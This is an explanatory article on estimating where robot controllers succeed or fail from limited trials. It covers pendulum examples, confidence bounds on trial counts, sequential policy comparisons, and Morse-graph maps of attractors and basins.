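# Mapping where a robot controller succeeds and fails from few trials, with statistical confidence

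## Attractors, basins and failure regions of a controlled robot

A robot and its controller form a dynamical system, which consists of a list of numbers describing the robot's condition and a rule for how those numbers change with time. The robot reaches its goal from some starting conditions, but from others it falls, circles or drifts out of the range in which it can work. Control theory has long had tools for telling these starting conditions apart when an engineer can write the rule as equations. Many robots now run on neural networks that nobody can usefully write as equations, so engineers have to map where the robot succeeds and fails from trials, often only a few.

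### A pendulum with a weak motor

The usual test case is balancing a pendulum upright on a motor shaft. *Analytic Estimation of Region of Attraction of an LQR Controller* (Gross, Maywald and colleagues, 2022) uses a pendulum with a mass of 0.676 kg about 0.45 m from the axis. The torque from gravity is greatest when the arm is horizontal, at 2.98 newton-metres (Nm), and the paper caps the motor torque at half of that, 1.49 Nm. The controller is a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which sets the torque as a weighted sum of angle and angular velocity. The weights are chosen for small deviations from upright, without accounting for the torque cap.

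Let θ be the angle from upright, ω the angular velocity, α the angular acceleration and u the motor torque. The pendulum then obeys

ml²α = mgl sin θ − bω + u, with u between −1.49 and 1.49 Nm,

where m is the mass, l its distance from the axis, g the acceleration of gravity and b a friction coefficient. The gravity term equals the cap when sin θ = 0.5, at 30 degrees. Release the pendulum from rest at 25 degrees and the motor can lift it back. Release it at 35 degrees and it falls, whatever torque the controller asks for.

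Whether the LQR controller succeeds depends on the pendulum's angular velocity as well as its angle. In one hardware run, the controller took over when the pendulum was about 75 degrees from upright but swinging back toward it at 4.4 radians per second, and it brought the pendulum to rest near the top. The starting states from which the controller succeeds therefore form a slanted region in the plane of angle and angular velocity.

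### What a success rate leaves out

Vieira, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *Morse Graphs*, simulated a similar pendulum from a grid of about 3.1 million starting states. An LQR controller reached upright within five seconds from 38.63% of them, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning did so from 18.56%. These percentages don't show which starting states succeed. They also depend on the grid's velocity range, which extended to 2π radians per second in either direction. A wider range would probably lower both percentages, even for the same pendulum.

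Averages can mislead more directly when trials are few. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) tested two learned controllers, or policies, that fold a T-shirt with two robot arms. They ran each policy five times from each of five starting arrangements and found similar success rates of 72% and 80%. Both policies succeeded every time from three of the arrangements. From the other two, one policy succeeded in three of ten trials and the other in five. If the team had tested one policy mostly on the easy arrangements and the other mostly on the hard ones, it could have concluded that the first was far better.

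The choice of starting states can also inflate every policy's success rate. *RoboRecover* (2026) compares standard starts with states that a robot reaches partway through a task after going off course. On LIBERO, a set of manipulation tasks, all six policies succeeded at least 85.17% of the time from the standard starts. The highest success rate from the off-course states was 64.40%, with the same tasks and success criterion.

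### State, closed loop and time-τ map

The state of a robot is the set of numbers that fix what it does next under its controller. For the pendulum these are θ and ω. The closed-loop system is the robot and controller joined together, so that the state determines the torque and the torque drives the state. A map of good and bad starts belongs to one closed-loop system, and a change to either half can invalidate it. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example with a pendulum on a moving cart. A controller trained on a simplified linear model stabilised that model from about 33% of 80,979 starts. The same controller stabilised a more realistic model of the laboratory rig from about 20%, while a controller trained on the realistic model managed 57%. (The sampled starts spread outward from ones already known to work, so these are not shares of a fixed range.)

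Leaving something out of the state has a similar effect. After their laboratory was reorganised, Kress-Gazit and colleagues reran one shirt-folding policy from four of the old starting arrangements. The policy had previously succeeded in 13 of 20 trials from those arrangements, but it failed in all eight new trials. Something that affected the policy's performance had changed, and the description of the starting arrangement did not include it.

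The time-τ map, here called φ, takes a state to the state reached after a fixed time τ. With τ = 1 second, φ takes "25 degrees, at rest" to the pendulum's state one second later, and applying φ again gives the state after two seconds. *Data-Efficient Characterization of the Global Dynamics of Robot Controllers with Confidence Guarantees* (Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) studies φ instead of the continuous motion, which requires only pairs of states, before and after, and no equation. A simulator computes φ in many small propagation steps. The five-second trials above used steps of 0.01 seconds, so one trial required up to 500 steps and the full grid up to about 1.6 billion.

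### Attractors, basins and the boundary between them

An attractor is a set of states to which all nearby trajectories converge. The upright rest point is one if the controller stabilizes it. The pendulum equation gives two more, one on each side, at 150 degrees from upright. There gravity again exerts a torque of exactly 1.49 Nm, the LQR controller opposes it with its maximum torque, and small disturbances die out. A pendulum that has failed can therefore come to rest 30 degrees short of hanging straight down, with its motor at full torque. Vieira and colleagues also found three attractors for their own LQR pendulum, only one of which contains the goal.

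An attractor can also be a repeating cycle. For example, a constant torque larger than mgl keeps a pendulum turning forever (Tedrake, 2024, *Underactuated Robotics*). A goal need not be an attractor. In simulations of a car that cannot reverse, Vieira and colleagues found two controllers under which some trajectories starting close to the goal left the working range. On hardware, the attractor may sit slightly off the goal. The real pendulum stopped just short of upright, probably because of friction.

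The basin of attraction is the set of states from which trajectories converge to a given attractor. Basins of different attractors cannot overlap, and the boundary between them is called the separatrix. For the capped pendulum, it passes through the rest point at 30 degrees, where the motor balances gravity but any small disturbance grows. Two trajectories that start very close together but on opposite sides of the separatrix converge to different attractors.

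Tedrake uses "region of attraction" and "basin of attraction" as synonyms, while the second Vieira paper, the data-efficient one, distinguishes them. The distinction is useful when the basin is unknown. A region of attraction is then a set shown or estimated to lie inside the basin, and it is usually smaller, sometimes much smaller. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) shows a pendulum converging from many states outside its certified region. *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026) reports estimates that cover on average 72.0% and 83.4% of the simulated region for a wheeled robot on two paths, and 19.1% for a quadrotor confined to a plane. The controller may still succeed from a state outside such a region. The dangerous error is a false positive, a state inside the region from which the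 controller fails.

### How far one trial reaches

A trial tests only one starting state, but a Lipschitz constant L of the time-τ map also bounds where nearby starts can lead. Two states a distance d apart are at most L × d apart after time τ. If L is 2, every start within 0.01 of the tested one will be within 0.02 of the trial's state after time τ.

The guarantee weakens each time φ is applied, and after ten applications the bound has grown from 0.01 to about 10, wider than the pendulum's whole range of angles. The final outcome can therefore jump at the separatrix even when φ is well behaved, and short trajectories are easier to generalise from than long ones.

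Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, call the existence of a Lipschitz constant a weak assumption that holds even when the controller is a neural network. Khattabi, Tacchi-Bénard and colleagues (2026), in *Data-driven approximation of regions of attraction*, also assume that Lipschitz bounds on the robot's equations of motion are known. For a black-box controller, which can be run but has no usable formula, an engineer usually has only an estimate of the constant, and a guarantee can fail if that estimate is too small.

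### Reaching the goal and staying safe

Convergence concerns only where the robot ends up, not how it gets there. Safety here means never breaking a stated limit, such as a maximum speed, a maximum torque or the end of a track. From a given starting state, the robot may break a limit and still converge, or stay within every limit and never converge.

For every run, Gross and colleagues recorded whether the pendulum ended upright and whether the controller stayed under the torque cap throughout. With their settings, the LQR formula gives a torque above the 1.49 Nm cap once a pendulum at rest is more than about 14 degrees from upright. A run that starts at 25 degrees therefore hits the cap, although it still converges. If full torque overheated the motor, that start would be unsafe even though the pendulum ends upright. Conversely, a pendulum that starts at 150 degrees breaks no speed limit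 but never reaches upright.

The failure region contains the states from which the controller misses its goal or breaks a safety limit. It is larger than the set of states outside the goal's basin whenever some trajectories converge to the goal but break a limit on the way. Proofs of convergence and safety also differ. Tedrake describes Lyapunov functions, energy-like quantities that can prove convergence, and barrier functions, which prove that trajectories never enter a forbidden set.

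Convergence is defined over infinite time, but every trial ends. With the five-second limit in the pendulum simulations, a start that would have needed six seconds to converge is recorded as a failure. A trial can show that the robot broke a safety limit, but a trial without a violation shows only that the robot stayed within the limit while the trial ran.

### Missing formulas and costly trials

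Tedrake notes that even a simple pendulum, whose equation of motion fits on one line, has in practice no closed-form solution for its angle over time. Classical methods analyze the equation without solving it, but they need explicit formulas for both the robot and the controller. An LQR controller has a short formula. A neural network can compute a torque for any state, but its formula has so many weights and nonlinear steps that the usual algebra cannot handle it. For this reason, Vieira and colleagues could not apply two classical Lyapunov techniques to the learned controllers in their comparison of methods. The robot's dynamics may also lack a formula, for instance when the robot touches objects or when its simulator is a large program.

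That leaves trials, which are expensive on hardware. *X2Real* (2026) lists what each one requires: access to a robot, often manual set-up, a scene reset, safety monitoring and someone to judge success. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) says that the cost limits many studies to a few dozen trials on one robot in one laboratory, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) puts the common range in robot manipulation at 10 to 60 trials. *RoboDojo* (2026), a test of manipulation policies, gives each policy 10 trials on each of 18 real tasks and 50 on each of 42 simulated tasks, for a total of 180 real trials and 2,100 simulated ones.

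The pendulum shows the same imbalance. Gross and colleagues made 570 hardware runs, and 100,000 simulations for each pendulum setting, which took about five hours per setting. They also took 50 states from each hardware run and treated each as a separate start, giving 28,500 data points. This is legitimate, since every state along a trajectory that ends upright is itself a good start. But all the points from one run have the same outcome, so they carry much less information than 28,500 separate trials would.

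Simulated trials take so little computation that they can cover a small state space densely. However, the resulting map describes the simulator, and the drop from 33% to 20% for the cart-mounted pendulum suggests how much results can change between one model and a more realistic one.

### What "95% confidence" can mean

A map drawn from few trials may be wrong, so its makers attach a confidence level. The phrase has two meanings.

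Frequentist confidence describes how often a procedure errs over repeated data. Suppose an engineer runs the pendulum from 100 random starts and applies a fixed rule that turns the results into a claim such as "the controller fails from at most a tenth of this range". Another 100 starts might lead to a different claim. At 95% confidence, if many engineers each drew their own 100 starts and applied the same rule, at most 5% of them would make a false claim in the long run. In a noiseless simulator, the same start always gives the same result, so the only randomness is in which starts the engineer draws.

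In the Bayesian sense, confidence is a degree of belief. The engineer starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible dynamics, and updates it with data from the trials. A level of 95% then means that the claim has a 95% probability given the prior and the data. If the prior favors smoother motion than the real pendulum has, that belief can be strong and wrong. Gaussian processes, statistical models that give a prediction and an uncertainty at every state, are commonly used this way, and Richards and colleagues call their treatment of uncertainty Bayesian. The confidence level in Vieira and colleagues' data-efficient method likewise depends on the assumption that the true time-τ map is a random draw from a Gaussian process.

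Under either meaning, the number of states the confidence level covers also matters. Pointwise confidence applies to each state taken singly, while simultaneous confidence applies to all the states at once and is much harder to get. If a map has a 5% chance of error at each of 10,000 states, it will be wrong at 500 of them on average, and every pendulum map an engineer draws may well contain an error somewhere. Vieira and colleagues chose pointwise confidence because it needs less data. It suits an engineer who will release the pendulum from one start, fixed in advance, but an engineer who intends to let it start anywhere in the mapped region needs simultaneous confidence.

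## Choosing the claim and the number of trials it needs

The number of trials an engineer needs depends mostly on the claim they have to support, so they should settle the claim before running the first trial. A few dozen trials can support a rough success rate, but without further assumptions, no number of trials can show that a controller succeeds from every state in a region.

### Four claims, from weakest to strongest

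The weakest claim is a success rate over a stated distribution of starts, for example "the pendulum reaches upright from at least 35% of random starts in this range of angles and velocities". It assumes that the trials are independent draws from that distribution and that the robot will meet the same distribution in use, but it assumes nothing about the dynamics. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) note in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, a paper on policies that imitate human demonstrations, that the number of state dimensions doesn't matter either. Fifty trials therefore estimate a humanoid's success rate as precisely as a pendulum's.

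A stronger claim is that at most a fraction ε of the starts in a given region fail. The statistics are the same as for a success rate, but an engineer can act on the result, for instance by switching on the LQR controller only inside the region. The statistics require the engineer to fix the region's outline before the trials and draw starts uniformly from inside it. If the engineer uses trial results to choose the region, testing it requires fresh trials.

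The claim that every start in a region succeeds is stronger still. Trials test only finitely many starts, and failures can lie between them, so the claim also needs something that relates neighbouring states, such as an explicit formula, a Lipschitz constant or a prior over possible dynamics. Suppose a Lipschitz constant extends each successful trial to a cell around its start, a hundredth of the range wide on each axis. Covering the pendulum's two-dimensional range then takes 10,000 trials, and covering a four-dimensional range takes 100 million.

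The strongest claim is a full map of attractors and basins, which shows what eventually happens from every state in the working range. It includes the every-start claim for the goal's basin and adds what happens elsewhere, for example whether a pendulum that misses upright comes to rest at 150 degrees or keeps turning. The engineer needs the trajectories themselves, not only a record of successes and failures. The map also requires an assumption about the dynamics between trajectories that holds across the whole range, and a way to treat trajectories that leave the range. Even then, a map with cells of finite size must leave some states near the separatrix undecided.

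### Trials without a failure

The claim that at most a fraction ε of a region fails has a simple trial count. Suppose an engineer draws n independent starts from the region and all of them succeed. If a fraction p of the region fails, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. For any p of ε or more, that probability is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. The engineer wants it to be no larger than δ, the accepted chance of a false claim. Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because ln(1 − ε) is negative, gives

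n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − ε).

At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the engineer needs 299 trials without a failure to claim a failing share ε below 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. The count is ln(δ)/ln(1 − ε), rounded up, which is roughly 3/ε because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε when ε is small.

By the same formula, the failure rate could still be as high as 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure, and 5.8% after 50. These are one-sided bounds, which put the whole 5% risk on underestimating the failure rate. A two-sided interval splits that risk between both ends, so its limit is weaker. For 20 successes in 20 trials, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives a two-sided lower bound of 83.2% on the success rate, while the one-sided bound is 86.1%.

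The formula limits the chance of a false claim, but a good controller can still fail the test. A controller that fails from 0.5% of the region, half the permitted share, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%. An engineer who expects occasional failures should plan a larger test that allows some failures.

### When a trial fails

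The Clopper-Pearson interval handles any number of failures. For k failures in n trials, its upper limit is the failure rate p at which k or fewer failures would have probability δ:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summed over i from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n. The lower limit comes from the same calculation for k or more failures, and a two-sided interval uses δ/2 at each end. With k = 0 the equation reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = δ, the zero-failure rule.

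One failure in 299 trials raises the one-sided upper limit on the failure rate from 1.0% to about 1.6%, so the engineer can no longer claim a limit of 1%. A plan that allows one failure needs 473 trials to support that claim.

An engineer who starts with 299 trials and, after a single failure, runs another 174 to reach 473 has two chances to pass. If the true failure rate is exactly 1%, the probability of no failures in the first 299 trials is 5.0%, and the probability of one failure followed by 174 successes is 2.6%. The total chance of passing is about 7.6%, rather than the 5% the engineer would report. Vincent and colleagues therefore tell evaluators to write down the number of trials and the rule for drawing starts before collecting any data. They also warn against conditions that drift during the test, such as the light in a laboratory at sunset.

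The Clopper-Pearson interval is slightly wider than necessary because the number of successes is always whole, so the interval's error rate is usually below the allowed δ. Vincent and colleagues add a random number between 0 and 1 to the success count, which makes the error rate exactly δ, but two engineers with identical results will report slightly different bounds. They tested the method by computing 100 bounds for each of five simulated tasks, using 40 trials per bound. Between 90% and 97% of the bounds held, against a target of 95%, while the observed success rate overestimated the true rate about half the time.

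In hardware tests, a policy that pours ice from a red cup into a sink succeeded in 38 of 50 trials when there were other objects on the table, none of them red. This gives a lower bound of 64.1% on its success rate. With another red object in view, it succeeded in 4 of 50 trials, which gives a lower bound of 3.5%. Each bound applies only to the setting in which the trials took place.

### What a 1% failing share can hide

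In several dimensions, a small share of the volume can span much of each axis. A cube that holds a fraction v of a d-dimensional range spans v^(1/d) of each axis. A cube with 1% of the volume therefore spans 10% of each axis in two dimensions, 32% in four, and 68% in the 12 dimensions of a typical quadrotor model.

For a pendulum mapped over all angles and over velocities up to 2π radians per second in either direction, a failing square that covers 1% of the area is 36 degrees wide and about 1.3 radians per second tall. An engineer would want to know about a hole that large, especially near upright. The size of hole that could go undetected shrinks slowly as trials are added. After 29,956 trials without a failure, a four-dimensional region may still contain a failing cube that spans 10% of each axis. Failures can also form a thin sheet that crosses the entire region but has very little volume.

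If some starts are up to c times as common in use as under uniform sampling, the bound on the failure rate grows from ε to c × ε. For example, a 1% bound becomes 10% if the robot starts ten times as often in one part of the region, because that part might be the failing pocket. Sampling methods that steer trials toward rare failures can find such pockets sooner, but the formulas above don't apply to their raw failure counts.

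### 80,979 starts for a pendulum on a cart

*Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* shows that a large sample can measure the volume of the region of stable starts precisely but may reveal little about its shape. The study simulated a cart-mounted pendulum, whose state has four numbers. At the start of each simulation, the cart was within 0.2 m of the track's centre and the pendulum within 0.2 radians of upright, with speeds up to 10 m/s and 10 radians per second. Each simulation lasted 40 seconds. A start counted as stable if the pendulum was within 0.05 radians of upright in the final second and the cart had never moved more than 0.2 m from the centre, so the criterion combines reaching the goal with a safety limit.

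The controller trained on the simplified linear model stabilised that model from 26,583 of the 80,979 starts, or 32.8%. If the starts were drawn independently and uniformly from the box, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the box from which the controller succeeds would be 32.5% to 33.2%.

But the researchers drew only the first 5,000 starts uniformly. They sampled the rest from growing neighbourhoods around starts that had already succeeded, looking for the outer edge of the region. These later starts depended on earlier results, so the binomial interval does not apply, and the region's true share of the box could be well above or below 32.8%.

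The first 5,000 starts were enough to estimate the stable region's volume, because 5,000 uniform draws give a margin of at most 1.4 percentage points, although the researchers had considered them too few to be statistically significant. They were too few to show the region's shape, and even 80,979 starts are sparse for that. Spread evenly over four dimensions, 80,979 starts would form a grid of about 17 points per axis, spaced 1.2 m/s apart in cart velocity. If the stable region were a cube with a third of the sampled volume, roughly half of its grid cells would lie in the outermost layer, where the outcome is least certain. Halving the error in the volume takes four times as many trials, while halving the grid spacing in four dimensions takes sixteen times as many, or about 1.3 million here.

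The study shows the region by projecting successful starts onto pairs of state variables. A point in such a plot looks stable if any sampled start with those two values succeeded, regardless of the other two, so the plot can hide a pocket of failures. The sample also has a visible hole near upright, where the researchers drew few starts. They assume the hole is stable because stable starts surround it. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow for a nonlinear system. The existing simulations may contain better evidence if any successful trajectories pass through the hole on their way to upright.

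### How robot learning groups choose their trial counts

Robot learning groups usually make the success-rate claim, often to show that one policy beats another. They run few trials on hardware. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) surveyed 13 recent papers that followed standard practice and found that 10 to 20 trials per condition was most common. None reported confidence intervals.

Ten trials give a margin of error of about 30 percentage points when the success rate is near 50%, according to *RoboLab* (2026). This simulation benchmark runs ten trials per task and therefore reports aggregate results. For a claim about a single task, it recommends at least 100 trials, which reduces the margin to 10 points. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) arrives at the same number for real robots. A margin of five points would take about 385 trials.

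Comparing two policies takes more trials than evaluating one, because both success rates are uncertain. *Physical AI* calculates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy, for a test with a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) reports one of the more careful designs. The Toyota Research Institute team ran 50 hardware trials and 200 simulated trials for each combination of task, policy and condition, about 1,800 hardware trials in all. The tests ran in random order, and the people running the robots did not know which policy they were testing. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* objects that the team chose 50 and 200 without deriving them. At a 50% success rate, these numbers of trials give margins of error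 of about 14 and 7 percentage points, enough to detect large differences on one task but not small ones. The team also made its tasks hard enough to aim for success rates near 50%, and says that a broader range of starting conditions can easily shift the rates, so its main results are differences between policies.

### Stopping early without losing the guarantee

Fixing the number of trials in advance wastes effort when one policy is clearly better. Stopping as soon as the results look convincing saves trials, but it inflates the error rate, just as extending a test from 299 trials to 473 does. Sequential tests account for repeated looks at the data.

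*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a test, called STEP, for success-or-failure results. The evaluator chooses a limit on the false-positive rate and a maximum number of trials per policy. STEP spreads the permitted risk evenly over the trials, so the chance of a false positive by the halfway point is at most half the limit. Before the robot moves, an optimisation finds, for each trial number, the largest set of success-count pairs that can justify stopping within the permitted risk. When the team instead applied a standard test designed for a fixed number of trials after every trial, the false-positive rate exceeded the limit.

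The table lists the team's comparisons. The false-positive limit was 5% for the hardware tests and 1% for the simulated ones. The ranges come from setting the maximum number of trials at 50, 200 or 500.

| Comparison | Success rates | Trials per policy or condition with STEP |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a spill, unfamiliar and familiar objects (hardware) | 28% and 80% | 8–13 |
| Folding a towel, less and more training (hardware) | 56% and 92% | 19–23 |
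| Carrot on a plate, more and fewer distracting objects (hardware) | 59% and 68% | undecided after 100 |
| Carrot on a plate, two policies (hardware) | 68% and 76% | undecided after 100 |
| Spoon on a towel, two policies (simulation) | 8.4% and 38.6% | 36 |
| Eggplant in a basket, two policies (simulation) | 40% and 56.4% | 131 |
| Stacking cubes, two policies (simulation) | 0% and 3% | 225 |

A large gap between two policies' success rates takes few trials to detect. The towel comparison could have stopped before reaching half of its 50 trials per policy. Snyder and colleagues estimate that the evaluator would need to allow for about 500 trials for each of the two carrot comparisons if the true rates equalled the observed ones. An undecided test doesn't show that the policies are equally good.

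*Beyond Binary Success* extends sequential testing to partial credit and other bounded scores. Its test keeps a running number that starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀) after each pair of trials. Here r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old policies, between 0 and 1, and ξ is a weight that the test sets from earlier results. If the new policy is no better, the number does not grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. An evaluator can therefore declare the new policy better whenever the number reaches 20, with a false-positive rate of at most 5%. With ξ fixed at 0.5, the number would pass 20 if only the new policy succeeded in each of the first eight pairs.

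On five hardware tasks from the Toyota study, a fixed design used 500 trials. STEP needed 376 with success or failure as the score, and the newer test needed 286 with partial credit. The two tests support different claims, because a policy can make more progress on average and still finish the task less often. Partial credit is therefore of little use to an engineer who wants to map only the starts from which the robot reaches the goal.

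Arkhangelskiy gets more precision by measuring how long each policy takes to succeed. In tests of four policies moving objects between bins, this distinguished the policies in two pairs with 25 and 30 trials per object. Arkhangelskiy estimates that detecting a five-point difference in success rate takes 600 to 1,500 paired trials per object. The timing test shows only that two policies behave differently, so a separate score is needed to determine which is better. The top two policies remained indistinguishable.

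Each pair of policies compared in a ranking adds a chance of error, and seven policies make 21 pairs. The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the permitted risk of error among all the pairs. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) gives a pair's share of the risk to the undecided pairs once that pair is settled, and sends new trials to policies in comparisons that still need data. On four policies from RoboArena, a crowd-sourced hardware benchmark, this roughly halved the number of trials compared with Bonferroni. With seven policies and 5,106 trials, the method identified the bottom two but could not separate the other five, whose average progress scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.46. The benchmark's own leaderboard method ranked all seven from the same data, but its order differed from the one it gave at 2,450 trials.

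### Counting independent trials

All these methods assume independent trials, which are easy to overcount. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated factory benchmark, each job starts from the state the previous job left behind, so the benchmark's statistical guidance is to count whole runs or account for the dependence between jobs. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* makes a similar point about claims for unseen objects, where the sample size is the number of objects, regardless of how many times the robot grasps each one.

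The same caution applies to the 28,500 data points that Gross and colleagues took from 570 pendulum runs. If every run had started from an independent random state and ended upright, the zero-failure rule with n = 570 would give an upper limit of about 0.5% on the share of such starts that fail. Using n = 28,500 would give 0.01%, which is fifty times lower than the runs justify.

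## Building a graph of the dynamics from short trajectories

The states along a single run don't work well as independent trials, but each one, paired with the state a moment later, shows how the pendulum moves in one part of its range. Enough pairs spread over the whole range can be enough to map all the attractors and basins, even if no single run lasts long enough to reach upright. Vieira and colleagues build such a map in simulation using a grid. They divide the state space into cells, run the system briefly from the corners of every cell, and draw arrows from each cell to the cells it can lead to. They then use the arrows to work out the long-term behaviour.

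### Cells, corners and arrows

The engineer first fixes a working range and divides it into equal cells. For the pendulum, Vieira and colleagues used the same range as in their dense simulations and divided each axis into 256 parts. This gave 65,536 cells, each 1.4 degrees wide and 0.049 radians per second tall. The angle axis wraps around, so the cells on either side of 180 degrees are neighbours.

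The simulator then runs for a time τ from each corner, and each run gives one value of the time-τ map φ. Neighbouring cells share corners, so there are about as many runs as cells. For the pendulum, τ was one second, or 100 propagation steps, so the runs took about 6.6 million steps in total.

The corner runs don't show where the rest of a cell goes, so the method uses a Lipschitz constant L of φ to fill the gap. No state in a rectangular cell is further from its nearest corner than half the cell's diagonal d. After time τ it is therefore within L × d/2 of the place that corner reached. The method draws a ball of this radius around the end state of each corner run, and an arrow from the cell to every cell the ball touches. For a cell ξ, the list of arrows is

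F(ξ) = all cells that meet the ball of radius Ld/2 around φ(v), for some corner v of ξ.

If L were 2, each ball in the pendulum's grid would be about 4.5 cells wide and 2.2 cells tall.

When L is a true bound, F is an outer approximation, meaning that it lists every cell the true dynamics could reach from each cell, and possibly more. Formally, the image of each cell must lie in the interior of the cells listed for it. An arrow from one cell to another means that the first may lead to the second, so extra arrows make the map less precise. A missing arrow can make the map wrong, because it rules out a transition that the dynamics could make.

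### Components and the Morse graph

A strongly connected component is a set of cells, as large as possible, in which every cell can be reached from every other by following arrows. Tarjan's algorithm finds all the components in one search. It follows arrows from cell to cell, numbers each new cell in the order it is found, and records the lowest-numbered cell that the search can get back to from there, ignoring cells already assigned to a component. If the search cannot get back from a cell to any earlier one, that cell and the unassigned cells found after it form a component. The running time grows in proportion to the number of cells plus arrows. Vieira and colleagues use a version that computes arrows as needed, because storing the whole graph would take too much memory.

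A component is recurrent if it contains at least one arrow, so a single cell with an arrow to itself counts. The arrows allow a trajectory to stay in a recurrent component forever, but it can visit any cell outside these components only once.

The Morse graph has one node for each recurrent component, and its edges show which components can lead to which. It has no cycles, because two components that led to each other would be a single component. The graphs in the 2022 experiments had tens of nodes. The attractors lie in the lowest nodes, which have no outgoing edges.

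### When a region is proved

A cell belongs to the region of attraction of a lowest node only if every path from the cell ends in that node. If some paths end in a different attractor, the arrows don't show which attractor a given state in the cell will reach.

The theorem of Vieira and colleagues makes this precise. Suppose F is an outer approximation, p is a lowest node, and p is the only recurrent component reachable from the cell ξ. Then for every state x in ξ, there is an n such that φⁿ(x), the state after n applications of φ, lies in one of p's cells.

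Since F is an outer approximation, every true trajectory follows arrows in the graph. There are finitely many cells, and a path cannot return to a component it has left, so it must eventually stay in one component. That component must be recurrent, and p is the only recurrent component the path can reach. Since p is a lowest node, the trajectory stays there once it enters.

The first step fails if an arrow is missing. For example, a cell on the pendulum's separatrix contains some states that reach upright and others that fall. If the engineer's value of L is too small, the ball may miss the cells on the falling side. All the remaining paths could then lead upright, and the map would place the whole cell, including the states that fall, in the region of attraction.

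When L is uncertain, Vieira and colleagues suggest running the system from a finer set of points inside each cell. In *Computation of Attractor Lattices for a Class of Hybrid Systems*, Kalies, Rivas and Wehbe (2026) draw arrows only to cells that sampled runs hit, and note that the resulting graphs are not rigorous outer approximations. *Rigorously Characterizing Dynamics with Machine Learning* (2025) aims to prove that an outer approximation exists, using piecewise linear approximations of the unknown map.

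The guarantee also does not cover what a trajectory does after it enters the cells of node p, where it may settle at the goal or circle around it. Vieira and colleagues chose cells small enough for at least one to fit inside the goal region, but a node can contain many cells.

### An example by hand

*Identifying Nonlinear Dynamics with High Confidence from Sparse Data* (Batko, Gameiro and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the construction with f(x) = 1.5·arctan(x) on the interval from −2 to 2, where f takes the place of φ. The function f has three rest points, at 0 and about ±1.451. The slope at 0 is 1.5, so nearby states move away from it, while the outer two are attractors. Every positive starting state converges to 1.451 and every negative one to −1.451.

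We divide the interval into four cells of width 1. Because f is increasing, it maps each cell to the interval between the images of the cell's endpoints, so this example needs no Lipschitz margin.

| Cell | Image | Arrows to |
|---|---|---|
| [−2, −1] | [−1.66, −1.18] | itself |
| [−1, 0] | [−1.18, 0] | [−2, −1], itself, [0, 1] |
| [0, 1] | [0, 1.18] | [−1, 0], itself, [1, 2] |
| [1, 2] | [1.18, 1.66] | itself |

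The two middle cells have arrows to each other because both images include 0, where the cells meet. They form one component, and each outer cell forms its own. All three components are recurrent, so the Morse graph has three nodes, with edges from the middle node to each outer node.

Paths from the cell [0, 1] lead to both attractors, so it stays undecided, although every state in it except 0 converges to 1.451. The proved part of the right-hand attractor's basin is [1, 2], which is half of the basin.

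The result that the graph proves still holds if f changes slightly. f maps the cell [1, 2] into itself with a margin of at least 0.178 at each end. Bailon, Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing High-dimensional Dynamics by Combinatorial-Topological Methods on a Latent Space*, call this margin the tolerance. Any continuous map that differs from f by less than 0.178 everywhere also keeps trajectories that start in [1, 2] inside it, though they may settle somewhere else in the cell.

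If f were a black box, the engineer would have only the runs from the cell corners and L, which is 1.5 here. The diagonal of a one-dimensional cell is its width, so the margin is 1.5 × 1/2 = 0.75. The enlarged image of [1, 2] starts at 0.43, which adds an arrow back to [0, 1]. The same happens on the left, so all four cells merge into one component. The graph would show a single attractor filling the whole interval, which is correct but useless. With cells of width 0.25, the margin falls to 0.19 and the two sides separate again.

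### Smaller cells and false recurrence

Smaller cells also sharpen the map when the images are exact, but some of the new cells look recurrent even though no trajectory stays in them. The cell [−0.75, −0.5] has the image [−0.97, −0.70], which overlaps the cell between −0.75 and −0.70, so the cell gets an arrow to itself and becomes a node of the Morse graph. But each application of f moves a state in this cell at least 0.195 to the left, so every state leaves after at most two applications.

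Halving the cell width removes this false recurrence. The cell [−0.75, −0.625] maps to about [−0.97, −0.84] and its neighbour [−0.625, −0.5] to about [−0.84, −0.70], so neither overlaps its own image. In general, a cell cannot overlap its image if it is narrower than the distance its states move in one application of the map.

States near a rest point hardly move, so some false recurrence remains there at any cell width. At width 1/8, the cells between −0.375 and −0.125 still map partly onto themselves, and so do their mirror images on the right. Three cells near the right-hand attractor, between 1.25 and 1.625, are recurrent, but only the middle one contains the rest point.

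Applied literally, the theorem would now give that middle cell a region of attraction no larger than the cell itself, because every path from outside passes through one of its recurrent neighbours. We can instead treat the three cells as one attractor, which Bailon and colleagues' definition of a region of attraction allows. Every path from the cells between 0.375 and 2 ends in this group. The proved region now covers 81% of the basin, up from 50% with four cells, and we know the attractor's position to within 0.375.

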